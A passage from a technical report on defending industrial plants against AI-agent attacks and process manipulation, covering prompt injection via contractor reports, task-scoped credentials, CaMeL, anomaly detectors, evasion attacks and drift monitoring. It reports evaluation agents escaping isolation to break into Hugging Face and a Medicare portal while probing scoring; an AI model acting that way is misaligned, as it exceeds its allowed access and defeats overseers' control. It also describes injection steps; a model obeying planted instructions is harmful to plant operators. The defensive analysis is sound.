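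The argument concerns current language models and does not rule out a future design with a firm boundary. Filters still have some value, but one that would be excellent against random faults can be weak against a persistent attacker. If a filter stops 99 per cent of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 100 variations has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one through. David C is especially wary of blocking known phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. He adds that attackers need to experiment, and their failed tool calls may give defenders an early warning.

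### Permissions for one task

The remedies therefore focus on what the agent can do after it has read something false. At the water works, each remedy would stop the change to the alarm limit in some circumstances.

| Remedy | How it stops the change | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| A short-lived credential for each task | Summarising reports requires no permission to change alarms | A false instruction that fits the task |
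| Permissions no wider than the requester's | The technician may not change alarm limits, so the agent may not either | The same report, read for an engineer who may |
| Approval of every write | An engineer sees the new limit before it takes effect | A harmful change that looks routine |
| Tracking where data came from | The gateway rejects a limit taken from a contractor's report | False data in a field that the report may supply |

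A credential for one task works as follows. The technician signs in and asks for the summary. An authorisation service then issues the agent a credential that names the agent, the technician and the task, lists the tools it may use, and expires after ten minutes. The permissions it grants are

allowed = P(agent) ∩ P(requester) ∩ P(task)

where P stands for a set of permissions and ∩ keeps only those that appear in every set. The service has to fix the task's permissions from the technician's request before the agent opens any document. If the agent could ask for more after reading the reports, the false sentence could tell it to do so.

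Naming the technician in the credential also helps with accountability. The log should show both that the agent acted and on whose behalf, especially if one agent hands part of a job to another. If the agent uses one permanent account for everyone, the log doesn't show which technician it was acting for, and if it borrows the technician's own login, its actions can't be told apart from the technician's.

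In February 2026, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents. The paper proposes a project to demonstrate how organisations could apply existing identity standards to these agents, so plants cannot yet use it as a purchasing specification.

Under a stricter rule, a model's privileges drop to those of anyone whose information it processes. David C credits the rule to an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. In the formula, each author's permissions become another set in the intersection. A contractor is only allowed to submit reports to the water works, so an agent that has read his report could no longer change an alarm or even create a work order.

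This would stop the attack but also prevent much of the agent's useful work. A shared maintenance log would be a particular problem, because it would have only the privileges of the least trusted person who can write in it. The water works could instead have a model with no tools read the reports and write the summary, and have the technician create any work order himself.

### Approval and fixed checks

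Many plants will want a person to approve each write. The approver needs to see both the proposed action and where the information behind it came from. "Raise the pump 3 alarm limit to 11" looks like ordinary maintenance, but an approver who can see that the number came from a contractor's email has a reason to check it. Approval also works only if people have time to consider each request, which they may not have during an emergency.

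*OperAItor* (2026) compared fixed rules with a second LLM as ways to check an AI agent's actions. In its simulated chemical plant, agents tried to manage faults before the faults stopped production. For the smallest model tested, Llama 3.2 3B, 13 scenarios ended in a plant stop with no checks, 7 with fixed rules, and 15 with an LLM as judge.

Three other models did better, with between 5 and 8 stops in the configurations that checked their actions, compared with 18 when no agent intervened. The experiment tested honest mistakes rather than attacks, and a stronger judge might have helped the small model. But an attack could also mislead an LLM judge, because it may read the same false text as the agent, whereas text in a report cannot change the result of a rule that compares a number with a limit.

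Designers can also leave the agent fewer decisions. GE Vernova's team first built an agent that planned its own searches of the control program. In the design that replaced it, the LLM at most selects one of eight permitted operations, ordinary software runs the search, and the LLM explains the result. The assistant declines any request that fits none of the eight.

| Measure | Agent plans the search | Fixed operations |
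|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 85% | 94% |
| Median response time | 14.2 seconds | 4.8 seconds |
| Time within which 95% of answers arrived | 108.6 seconds | 12.7 seconds |
| Searches per question | 0 to 31 | A fixed plan |

The agent sometimes answered without searching. Fu and Gabriel used only 40 questions, generated from templates around one alarm, and an LLM scored the answers, so the accuracy figures are approximate. They also did not test resistance to prompt injection, but false text in such a system could at worst cause it to run the wrong read-only search or distort its explanation. The safer, restricted design was also faster and apparently more accurate.

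### CaMeL: tracking where each value came from

Some jobs vary too much for a list of eight operations. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, presents CaMeL, a design that lets a model plan freely but prevents untrusted text from changing the plan. David C calls the paper one of the first major publications on mitigating prompt injection through design.

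Suppose the technician asks the agent to read the latest report on pump 3 and create a work order for the recommended repair. CaMeL would handle this in four steps.

1. A planning model sees the technician's request but not the report. It writes a short program: fetch the report, extract the part number and the date, and create a work order for pump 3 with those two values.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the report and returns a part number and a date in a fixed format.
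3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It attaches a label to every value to record where it came from and who may see it, and carries the labels over to anything calculated from those values.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels with a policy. It allows the call, refuses it or asks the technician.

The sentence about the alarm limit now has no effect, because the program contains no step that changes an alarm. Even if the second model is completely deceived, it can only return a part number and a date. As with a parameterised query, the program is fixed before the untrusted text arrives, and the text can only supply values.

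An intruder can still put false values in the blanks, such as a repair date three years away, which would then appear in the work order. The labels would let the water works require approval for any date that comes from a contractor and is more than 30 days away. But someone has to write such a policy for every tool, and a policy that requires approval too often will train people to click "yes" without checking.

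Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office tasks such as email, bank payments and travel booking. CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks with its security guarantee in force, while an unprotected agent completed 84 per cent. That reduction seems acceptable for an agent with write access to a plant, but AgentDojo contains no plant tasks, and the reduction could be larger there.

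One reason to expect a larger loss is that maintenance staff often want an agent to follow instructions in a document. CaMeL's planner cannot write a program for a legitimate request such as "Carry out the restart procedure in the manual" without reading the manual, but if it reads the manual, the manual's author controls the plan. Engineers could avoid this by reviewing each procedure once and turning it into a fixed program that the agent may call by name. Each procedure would then have a version number and an approval, like the plant's other controlled documents.

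CaMeL's guarantee covers the agent's actions and the movement of data, but not the accuracy of the text the agent writes. A technician who asks for a summary of a report can still get one that omits a cracked bearing, because the model that reads the report may follow an instruction in it to leave the bearing out.

### When the developer's own agents get out

An agent can acquire an aim that its operator never gave it even without prompt injection. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents took part, and concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked. In June, a developer's own agents had also reached Australia's Medicare portal without authorisation, though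 neither target was an industrial plant.

These cases matter for containment because CaMeL and the rule about authors assume that the danger comes from outside text, and would not restrain a planning model that went beyond its task without such text prompting it. Limits on credentials and network connections apply in either case, provided that software outside the agent enforces them. The water works should let the agent's server connect only to the few addresses it needs, and block outgoing traffic as strictly as incoming. If it runs several agents, each should have its own credentials and be able to reach the others only through the gateway.

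Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. So a utility that buys an agent as a cloud service cannot assume that the supplier will notice trouble first. Its own staff need to be able to cut the agent off at the gateway without waiting for the supplier.

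## Detecting anomalies in the physical process

An access check will allow a harmful command that comes from an authorized program in the correct format. But the command still changes the process, and an attacker who wants to hide the change must also falsify measurements. Process detectors look for the resulting inconsistencies in sensor readings and actuator states. They work the same way whether the cause is an intruder, a badly trained model or a worn pump.

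### Baselines and specifications

CISA's zero trust guide covers both baseline-based and specification-based detection. At the water works, a baseline detector might learn that the chlorine residual stays between 0.7 and 0.9 milligrams per litre at night. A specification might require the chlorine pump to show flow whenever it is running.

With a baseline, engineers don't have to write rules, but if nobody washed a filter during the learning period, the first filter wash will set off an alarm. CISA suggests that people who know the process add fixed rules for rare events, such as a command that disables a component or switches the primary controller. Past data contains few examples of these commands, but an engineer knows when they are legitimate. CISA also recommends monitoring how often each device sends messages. If messages arrive too often, another machine may be imitating the device.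 This check works even when the vendor's data format is undocumented.

Most signals in a plant can be monitored with little or no modelling. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, recorded network traffic at a large US water facility with more than 100 controllers. They classed 91.5 per cent of the signals as constant, 5.3 per cent as discrete and only 3.2 per cent as continuous. An alarm on any change is enough for a constant signal. Continuous signals, such as levels, flows and chemical concentrations, are harder to monitor because a false value can lie well inside the normal range.

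### Predicting the next reading

For a continuous signal, the detector predicts each reading and compares the prediction with the measurement. Control engineers call the difference the residual. It has nothing to do with the chlorine residual, so "prediction error" is a clearer name at a water works. If y(k) is reading number k and ŷ(k) is its predicted value, the error is

r(k) = y(k) − ŷ(k)

The prediction can come from physics. For example, engineers can calculate a tank's next level from the flows into and out of it. If they have no usable equation, they can fit a model to past data. An autoregressive model predicts the next reading as a weighted sum of the last few readings. A state-space model also uses the commands sent to pumps and valves, so it can predict that a level will rise after a valve opens. Urbina and colleagues found that state-space models limited attackers better than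 autoregressive models did.

The simplest test raises an alarm when a single error exceeds a limit. It forgets each reading at once, so a small error can continue indefinitely without an alarm. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds the errors up:

S(k+1) = max(0, S(k) + |r(k)| − d)

S starts at zero, and d is an allowance for ordinary noise. The detector raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold, then resets S to zero. Engineers choose d slightly larger than the average size of the error in normal operation, so that S keeps falling back to zero when nothing is wrong.

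Suppose the water works has a steady dose of 2.0 and a chlorine demand of 1.2, which gives an expected chlorine level of 0.80. It checks five readings using a limit of 0.06 for a single error, an allowance d of 0.02 and a threshold of 0.09 for S.

| Reading | Expected | Measured | Size of error | S after the reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
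| 3 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.10 (alarm) |

No single error reaches 0.06, but the sum passes its threshold at the fifth reading. The alarm doesn't reveal the cause, which could be a false signal, a dirty probe or a small rise in chlorine demand. Because the formula ignores the sign of the error, a probe that jumps above and below the right value can also set off the alarm.

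Neither test would catch the intruder who freezes the chlorine analyser at 0.80 while the demand rises, because the false reading matches the prediction and the error is zero. Detecting this attack requires a second signal that depends on the true chlorine level. A fixed rule that flags unchanging readings might also help, since the last digit of a real analyser's reading usually flickers, but the intruder could imitate the flicker.

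### An autoencoder in place of equations

A plant with dozens of interacting signals is difficult to describe in equations, but an autoencoder can learn the relations between the signals from data. For a plant with 51 signals, the network might compress each set of 51 readings to ten numbers and then expand those back to 51. Developers train it on data from normal operation to make the output as close as possible to the input. The network can't store 51 independent values in ten numbers, so it has to use regularities, such as a level that falls whenever a certain pump runs.

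The detector then scores each new set of readings by its total squared error:

E = Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

Here xᵢ is a reading and x̂ᵢ is the network's reconstruction of it. Developers often set the alarm threshold just above the errors they see in normal data.

Suppose the network monitors only two signals, a pump's speed in per cent and its flow in cubic metres an hour, and the flow is always twice the speed. The network can store both as one number, so it reconstructs a speed of 10 and a flow of 20 perfectly. If someone falsifies the flow as 14, no single stored number fits both readings. The closest pair that obeys the rule is a speed of 7.6 and a flow of 15.2, so E is 2.4² + 1.2² = 7.2, which would exceed a sensible threshold and trigger an alarm.

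The network learns operators' habits as readily as physical laws. If operators happened to wash filters only on dry days during the training period, a wash on a wet day would look as anomalous as a pump that moves no water. Other neural networks predict the next reading instead of reconstructing the present one, but the alarm still depends on the size of the error. Long short-term memory (LSTM) networks, for example, carry information forward along a sequence, and graph networks learn which sensors help predict which others.

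### Scores on a water-treatment testbed

Researchers usually compare these detectors on SWaT, a room-sized testbed in Singapore that treats water in six stages. These run from raw-water storage through chemical dosing and fine filtration to reverse osmosis, which uses pressure to force water through a membrane. Each stage has its own PLC and a backup.

*System-Aware Contextual Digital Twin for ICS Anomaly Diagnosis* (Woo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 methods on the SWaT records and on records from WADI, a water-distribution testbed. Precision (P) is the share of alarms that coincide with an attack, and recall (R) is the share of attack time that a method flags. F1 combines the two as 2PR/(P + R).

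| Method | SWaT precision | SWaT recall | SWaT F1 | WADI F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis, a classical statistical method | 24.9% | 21.6% | 23.2% | 9.9% |
| Plain autoencoder | 72.6% | 52.6% | 61.0% | 34.4% |
| GDN, a graph network | 99.4% | 68.1% | 80.8% | 56.9% |
| FuSAGNet, which also learns sensor relations | 98.8% | 72.6% | 83.7% | 60.7% |
| SCDT, the team's own method | 96.2% | 83.1% | 89.2% | 58.3% |

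SCDT learns a separate normal range for each combination of valve and pump states. For example, a rising tank level is normal when the inlet valve is open but suspicious when the valve is closed. SCDT outperforms the other methods tested on SWaT but does slightly worse than FuSAGNet on WADI, where many valve and pump combinations occur too rarely to yield a reliable range. A good score on one small plant is therefore weak evidence that a method will work well on another. Woo and colleagues took some of the other methods' results from earlier papers, so differences of a few points may not mean much.

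### When one hit counts as a whole attack

A scoring convention called point adjustment inflates many published F1 scores. If a detector flags even one moment of an attack, the scorer counts every moment of that attack as detected. The convention exists because one alarm may be enough to send an operator to look, but it also lets a detector that learned nothing score very well.

A hypothetical test lasts 100,000 seconds and includes eight attacks of 1,500 seconds each. The attacks fill 12 per cent of the test, about the same share as in SWaT. A program that flags one second in a hundred at random would flag about 120 seconds of attack and 880 of normal operation.

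| Measure | Before point adjustment | After point adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Attack seconds counted as found | 120 of 12,000 | 12,000 of 12,000 |
| False alarms | 880 | 880 |
| Precision | 12% | 93% |
| Recall | 1% | 100% |
| F1 | 0.02 | 0.96 |

The program will almost certainly hit every attack at least once, because its chance of missing one of this length is about 1 in 3.5 million.

*Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated the problem on real benchmarks. Random scores beat the leading methods on most datasets after point adjustment but came last without it, according to the summary in *Self-Supervised Time-Series Anomaly Detection Using Learnable Data Augmentation* (2024). Kim, Choi and colleagues also found that an untrained model performed about as well as existing methods even without point adjustment. Point adjustment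 therefore explains only part of the inflated confidence, and some trained detectors may have learned little that helps.

Several replacements make it harder for guesses to score well. One, called PA%K, applies the adjustment only if the detector has flagged at least K per cent of the attack. With K set at 10, the random program in the example would gain nothing. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) describes another that counts an attack as found only if an alarm comes within a fixed time of the attack's start, which also suits plants where a late alarm is useless. *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) points out that plain scoring of each moment also resists random guessing.

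The replacements can still mislead if researchers run a detector many times and report the best result. In *Did We Actually Fix It?*, Lyu (2026) tested them with random detectors on six benchmarks, though not on SWaT. Lyu called a metric gameable if a random detector reached 90 per cent of the best real detector's score on at least a quarter of the data series. No replacement was gameable in a single run. Affiliation-F1, which gives credit for alarms near an attack, became gameable when Lyu took the best of three runs. Metrics based on the trade-off between detections and the false-alarm rate became gameable at about 9 to 11 runs. PA%K and metrics based on precision and recall remained hard to game almost throughout. A buyer comparing detectors should therefore ask for a score on PA%K or a precision-recall metric, and for the number of runs behind it.

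### Different attacks under one label

SWaT and similar datasets label each moment as either normal or under attack, although operators respond differently to different attacks. They may order an immediate shutdown if a valve slams shut, but may recalibrate a slowly drifting sensor over several hours. *Between Zeros and Ones* (Kampourakis, Kampourakis and colleagues, 2026) sorts the attack data in SWaT, WADI and HAI by five visible patterns: drift, spikes, oscillation, repetition and frequent switching of pumps or valves. HAI comes from a partly simulated plant with a boiler, a turbine and water treatment.

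In the HAI dataset, signals had larger jumps during attacks than during normal operation, but in SWaT the jumps were much smaller during attacks. The largest jump in a stretch of 60 SWaT readings was typically 0.03 standard deviations during attacks and 0.22 otherwise, apparently because many attacks froze a signal. A detector that looks for sudden changes might do well on HAI but miss many of the attacks in SWaT.

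Kampourakis and colleagues then trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. They used it first only to separate attacks from normal operation, and then also to identify each attack's main pattern. Each score is an average of the F1 scores for the individual categories.

| Dataset | Attack or normal | Which pattern |
|---|---|---|
| SWaT | 85.4% | 37.8% |
| WADI | 85.2% | 42.9% |
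| HAI | 76.7% | 58.0% |

Naming a pattern is a harder task, so this fall does not mean that the classifier missed more attacks. The labels also came from the team's own formulas, which assign each stretch of data to one category even when it shows several patterns. Two team members checked 60 stretches by eye and agreed with the formulas on 59, but they had designed the formulas themselves. For an operator, the result suggests that a detector with a good overall score may still be poor at distinguishing an emergency from a maintenance job.

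### How rare attacks affect the alarms

Even a fairly calculated score on SWaT is a poor guide to how often an operator can believe an alarm, because attacks fill 12.1 per cent of the SWaT test data but a tiny fraction of a working plant's year. Suppose a plant suffers one 60-minute attack a year. Its detector makes one decision a minute, flags 90 per cent of the attack minutes and raises a false alarm in 0.1 per cent of normal minutes.

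- A year has 525,600 minutes, of which 525,540 are normal.
- False alarms: 525,540 × 0.001 ≈ 526.
- True alarms: 60 × 0.9 = 54.
- Share of alarms that are real: 54 ÷ (526 + 54) ≈ 9 per cent.

Even 9 per cent overstates how often an investigation would find an attack, because all 54 true alarms fall within the same hour. If the false alarms are scattered through the year and staff investigate each one separately, only one investigation in 527 finds an attack. At 20 minutes each, the false alarms would take about 175 hours of work.

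The best SWaT result in the comparison by Woo and colleagues looks much worse by this measure. Its precision of 96.2 per cent and recall of 83.1 per cent imply a false-alarm rate of roughly 0.45 per cent in normal operation. At one decision a minute, that would mean about 2,400 false alarms a year and 50 true ones, so only about 2 per cent of alarms would be real. The detector's error rates would be the same as in the published test, but there would be far more normal minutes for each minute of attack.

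Urbina and colleagues recommend reporting the average time between false alarms instead of a percentage. An operator can judge whether one false alarm every 17 hours is tolerable, whereas a rate of 0.1 per cent sounds negligible. The figure should cover the whole plant, because a hundred detectors with that rate would together produce a false alarm about every ten minutes.

Operators can reduce the number of false alarms by requiring several alarms close together. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, three in a row would be extremely rare if they were independent, but false alarms often have a lasting cause, such as a dirty probe, and then arrive in long runs. CISA considers operators' help essential for reducing false positives. At the water works, an operator could mark an alarm as the result of a filter wash, so that engineers can add this mode to the baseline. Someone should confirm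 the wash first, because an attacker could try to get abnormal data accepted in the same way.

### Limiting the damage of an undetected attack

An attacker who knows how a detector works can try to stay below its threshold. Urbina and colleagues assume the worst case, in which the attacker controls a sensor or actuator, knows the process model, the test and the threshold, and adapts if the threshold is lowered. Since the detection rate is always zero under these assumptions, they instead measure how far the attacker can move the process in a given time without raising an alarm, and compare that with the average time between false alarms.

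CUSUM limits the damage better than a single-reading test because small errors count towards its threshold. This matters most when each prediction starts from the last reported value, as with a tank level, because the hidden changes then add up. Over n readings, a single-reading limit L allows a total false change of up to n × L. With CUSUM, the total can't exceed the threshold plus n × d. In the chlorine example, ten readings would allow a hidden change of 0.60 under the single-reading test but only 0.29 under CUSUM. Neither test stops the drift completely, so the plant still needs occasional independent measurements.

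Urbina and colleagues tested the idea on SWaT's equipment. In one experiment, the attacker tried to overflow a tank by reporting a level that rose more slowly than the real one. The controller closes the inlet at a reported level of 0.8 metres and the tank overflows at 1.1, so the attacker needed to hide 0.3 metres of water. The single-reading test prevented an overflow only with a very low threshold, which caused many false alarms. CUSUM kept the hidden water below 0.3 metres with an average of 170 minutes between false alarms.

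Urbina and colleagues consider that rate of false alarms tolerable, but it amounts to eight or nine a day from one tank. They estimated the rate from an eight-hour run without attacks, which can have included only about three false alarms. The experiment clearly shows that CUSUM is the better test, but it is less clear that a full-sized plant could use it at that setting.

The second experiment concerned pH, which the plant controls by adding acid. A pH below 5 can damage the filter membranes. A simple linear model combined with CUSUM detected every ordinary attack the team tried, but it could not stop a well-informed attacker from pushing the pH below 5. This took the attacker over five minutes against a more detailed nonlinear model, compared with under three against the less detailed models. The attacker eventually succeeded against all of them, so the extra minutes help only if someone,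 or a separate safety device, can act in that time.

False commands to actuators were harder to hide than false sensor readings, because an attacker can't predict exactly how the real process will respond. In simulations, a controller with an integral term, which corrects for accumulated error, reduced the damage from hidden actuator attacks. An operator may therefore gain some protection by adjusting the control loop without changing the detector.

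### Hiding from a learned detector

Attackers with less access can also defeat neural-network detectors. *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2020) examines attackers who can alter some of the readings. These evasion attacks leave the training data unchanged, unlike the poisoning experiments on SWaT.

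Erba and colleagues found that replaying old, normal readings raised more alarms when the attacker controlled less than 95 per cent of the signals, because the replayed readings no longer agreed with the genuine ones. Security researchers often treat replay as a very strong attack, but in a plant with 51 signals the attacker would need to control at least 49 to avoid this effect. Network zones make that harder, since an intruder who controls one PLC usually controls only the sensors connected to it.

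Erba and colleagues then built two attacks that need only some of the sensors, because they produce false readings that preserve the relations between signals. Some were black-box attacks, which require no access to the detector's internal parameters. They worked against autoencoders, LSTM networks and convolutional networks, which detect local patterns. The team also ran the attacks in real time on an industrial testbed. An operator therefore can't rely on keeping the model secret, and replacing one kind of neural network with another may not help much.

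### Training detectors against generated attacks

Several teams have tried to strengthen detectors by using automated attacks to find their weaknesses. In *Developing a Strong CPS Defender* (Hu, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), a program searches for varied manipulations that push a system outside its safe limits. The detector then trains on the data it misclassified, along with examples from earlier rounds so that it does not forget them.

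Hu and colleagues tested their detector on the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulation of a chemical plant, and on a real robot arm that stacks blocks. They compared it with an LSTM and other networks that flag large prediction errors. The results below are for attacks that the detectors had not seen in training.

| System | Detector | Attacks found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical plant | Trained against the attacker | 89 of 103 | 7 of 103 |
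| Chemical plant | LSTM | 103 of 103 | 36 of 103 |
| Robot arm | Trained against the attacker | 38 of 44 | 0 of 44 |
| Robot arm | LSTM | 14 of 44 | 0 of 44 |

On the chemical plant, the new detector made fewer detections but raised far fewer false alarms. It flagged only 36 per cent of individual attack samples, and it counted an attack only after 100 consecutive suspicious segments, so it may miss brief attacks. It was clearly better on the robot arm, where most signals are either on or off and a single wrong one hardly changes the total prediction error.

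The same program generated the training and test attacks, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that it may not cover everything an intelligent attacker would try. Urbina and colleagues set a harder test, in which the attacker knows the finished detector and adapts to it. The method also requires a system that engineers can safely attack hundreds of times, so a waterworks would have to use a simulation, and the detector might learn the simulation's inaccuracies.

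Malikussaid and Sutiyo (2025), in *Autonomous Cyber Resilience via a Co-Evolutionary Arms Race*, propose a similar contest inside a digital twin, a detailed software copy of a plant. Their attacker learns by trial and error and earns a reward for disrupting the process while avoiding detection, which is closer to a real intruder's aim. They tested the method on Tennessee Eastman and SWaT and report that the repeated rounds themselves significantly improved the detection of new attacks. Any such detector becomes open to poisoning again if it later retrains on live plant data.

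Using more kinds of evidence can also make evasion harder. *Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems Based on Cross-Domain Representation Learning* (Zhan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combines sensor readings with network traffic in one model. A forged water level may look physically plausible but come from a device that communicates at unusual times. The team reports better accuracy than earlier methods on water-treatment data. An attacker would have to disguise the traffic as well as the readings, although one who takes over the genuine sensor might not change the traffic at all. To evade the 2026 method of Woo and colleagues, a false reading has to be normal for the current positions of the valves and pumps. They tested it only on recorded attacks, which could not adapt to it.

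### Whether explanations help operators

An alarm that gives only a score leaves the operator to search dozens of signals for the cause. Some detectors therefore rank the signals by their share of the error, and newer ones use a language model to describe the problem. There is still little evidence that this helps operators.

Ranking signals by the autoencoder's error can point to the wrong instrument. In the example with two signals, someone falsified the flow, but the error was 2.4 for the pump speed and 1.2 for the flow. An operator who trusted the ranking would inspect the pump first. Developers usually rescale signals before training, which here would make the two errors equal and the ranking useless. A physical equation may not identify the faulty instrument either, because a mismatch between a tank's level and its flows could come from the level sensor or either flow meter.

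Woo and colleagues give a language model the detector's findings instead of raw readings, because they think the model is likely to invent explanations from numbers alone. The model receives the current valve and pump states, the rules that normally apply and how the new data departs from them, and suggests what to check. In the one SWaT attack they describe in detail, an intruder forced an inlet valve open until a tank overflowed. The model's explanation named that valve and a pump as the main suspects, which would have been a useful start.

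One successful example does not show how often the explanations are right, and no operators took part in the test. In this design, the language model can't overrule a clear decision by the detector. But when the detector finds no matching rule, the model also decides whether the data is abnormal, so a plant should test those decisions as it would test any other detector's.

Malikussaid and Sutiyo add explanations to earn operators' trust. But operators might also trust a fluent explanation that is wrong, and go to the wrong valve during an attack. A useful trial would give operators recorded incidents, some with correct explanations, some with wrong ones and some with none, and measure how quickly they found the true cause and how often wrong explanations misled them. Until a vendor can show such results, operators should treat an explanation as a suggestion about where to look first and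 check it against an instrument whose readings did not contribute to the alarm.

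## Monitoring the model itself

A process detector can show that the chlorine level is wrong, but not whether the model caused it, so staff have to watch the model as well. CISA advises operators to list their AI components and everything that relies on them, log the components' inputs and outputs, and define a known good state to restore. Staff at the water works can watch five things.

| What staff watch | What it can catch | What it misses |
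|---|---|---|
| Inputs | New river conditions, a change of units, a sensor that has shifted | False readings that look ordinary |
| Outputs | Erratic proposals, a bad update | A steady wrong answer |
| Internal confidence | Cases in which the model is unsure | Confident mistakes |
| Later accuracy | Errors from any cause, once the true result is known | Errors that a faulty sensor hides |
| The model's file and server | A swapped file, new settings, an intruder's programs | An intact model that receives false data |

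### Testing whether the inputs have changed

A wet autumn may raise the river's turbidity above the levels common in the training data, a change statisticians call covariate shift. In concept drift, the inputs look the same but the right answer changes. For example, the river might carry more dissolved organic matter, which uses up chlorine without clouding the water. Water with a turbidity of 0.5 would then need more chlorine than before.

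The population stability index (PSI), which banks use to check credit-scoring models, measures a shift in one input. Engineers divide the input's range into bands and compare how often readings fall into each:

PSI = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) · ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here qᵢ is the share of training readings in band i, pᵢ is the share of recent readings in it, and ln is the natural logarithm. The turbidity figures below are hypothetical.

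| Turbidity | Training data | Last week | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 50% | 30% | 0.102 |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| 0.6 to 1.0 | 15% | 25% | 0.051 |
| Above 1.0 | 5% | 15% | 0.110 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.263 |

By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change and one above 0.25 means a substantial change, so last week's water was clearly different. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) reports that some statisticians prefer properly calculated critical values to these fixed limits. The index also becomes infinite if a band contains readings in one period but none in the other, so engineers have to choose the bands carefully.

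PSI would quickly detect a new turbidity meter that reports in different units, a kind of change the NSA lists among the causes of drift. It is much worse at detecting a short attack. An hour of false readings makes up only 0.6 per cent of a week's data and would hardly change the result. PSI also cannot detect concept drift, because it doesn't compare the inputs with the correct outputs.

A fixed limit may not suit a plant whose data constantly fluctuate. *End-to-End Data Quality-Driven Framework for Machine Learning in Production Environment* (2025) therefore uses a test that adapts as new data arrive. This should reduce false alarms, but like a retrained baseline, the test could adapt to an attacker's slow changes.

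### Drift in a power station and a testbed

*From drift to adaptation to the failed ml model* (Ashraf, Ansar and colleagues, 2026) measured drift at a 660-megawatt thermal power station. The researchers trained neural networks on part of January's data to predict the pressure drop across an air preheater, a heat exchanger that warms air on its way to the furnace. They then ran the networks on stored data from the rest of January and from April.

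Between the two months, PSI ranged from 1.89 for the pressure drop to 23.15 for the temperature of one incoming air stream. Even the lowest value is more than seven times the usual threshold for a substantial change. The correlations between variables also changed. The team counted a model as failed when its average daily error exceeded twice its test error three times in a row, which happened between 7 and 10 April.

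The study shows that a model with excellent test results can become unreliable within three months, but not exactly why. The team also changed the interval between readings from ten minutes to eight, which Ashraf and colleagues acknowledge may have contributed. PSI compared whole months, so it could not have shown the operators in which week the model would fail.

Detectors drift as well. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) describes one trained on 2015 data from SWaT, the water-treatment testbed. Its threshold should have allowed about one false alarm every three hours. On attack-free records from 2017, the detector raised three or four an hour, many of them from the same few sensors.

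The team then recalibrated the threshold with the 2017 data. On records from 2019, the false-alarm rate returned to its target, but the detector no longer detected attacks effectively. Training a new detector on the 2017 data gave the same result. The 2019 sensor records contain only 11 attacks, so it is uncertain how much detection worsened. An operator who judged this detector by its false alarms would have thought it was working again. After any recalibration, staff should test a detector on known attacks as well as on normal data.

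### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

PSI compares many readings at once, but the model has to propose a dose for each new set of readings. A simple way to check one set is the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how the inputs usually vary together. For two inputs it is

D² = (a² − 2ρab + b²) / (1 − ρ²)

Here a and b are the distances of the two readings from their averages, in standard deviations, and ρ is the correlation between the inputs. Suppose the water works usually reduces the flow when turbidity is high, which gives a correlation of −0.8. If turbidity is two standard deviations above average and flow is two below, D is 2.1, which is normal. If both are two above average, D is 6.3. Each reading is ordinary by itself, but the combination is very rare in the training data, so the plant could ask an operator to review the dose.

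With images or long vibration signals, developers usually calculate the distance using features that a neural network has learned. Others use the network's confidence in its answer. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested both approaches in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* and found serious weaknesses.

The researchers trained one network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and then showed it dogs. The distance method was barely better than chance at flagging the dogs as unfamiliar, because the training had not required the network to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat. In a larger test of 14 image models, the researchers set the confidence threshold so that 95 per cent of familiar images passed. On average, more than 60 per cent of unfamiliar images also passed.

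These tests used images and text, so the percentages don't apply directly to plant data. The chlorine model has only three inputs, and engineers can calculate the distance from the raw readings, before the model has discarded any information. The pump's vibration monitor probably needs learned features, so it might confidently classify a damaged bearing as sound if its training data didn't include that kind of damage.

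The chlorine model doesn't output a confidence score, but developers could train five versions and measure how much their proposed doses differ. Li and colleagues argue that such signals become less useful for spotting unfamiliar inputs as the training data grow, because the uncertainty about the model's parameters shrinks. With a million rows of training data, all five versions might output the same wrong dose.

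Retraining can also change how well a monitor works. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 21 detectors of unfamiliar inputs on 56 models and found that the results depended on how developers had trained each model. Engineers who update a model should therefore retest its monitor.

### Control charts for the outputs

In CISA's example of statistical process control, staff follow a maintenance model's downtime predictions on a chart, ideally on their existing HMI screens.

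A basic control chart has a centre line at the average prediction and limits three standard deviations above and below it. For single values, engineers often estimate the standard deviation from the average difference between one value and the next:

σ ≈ average difference / 1.128

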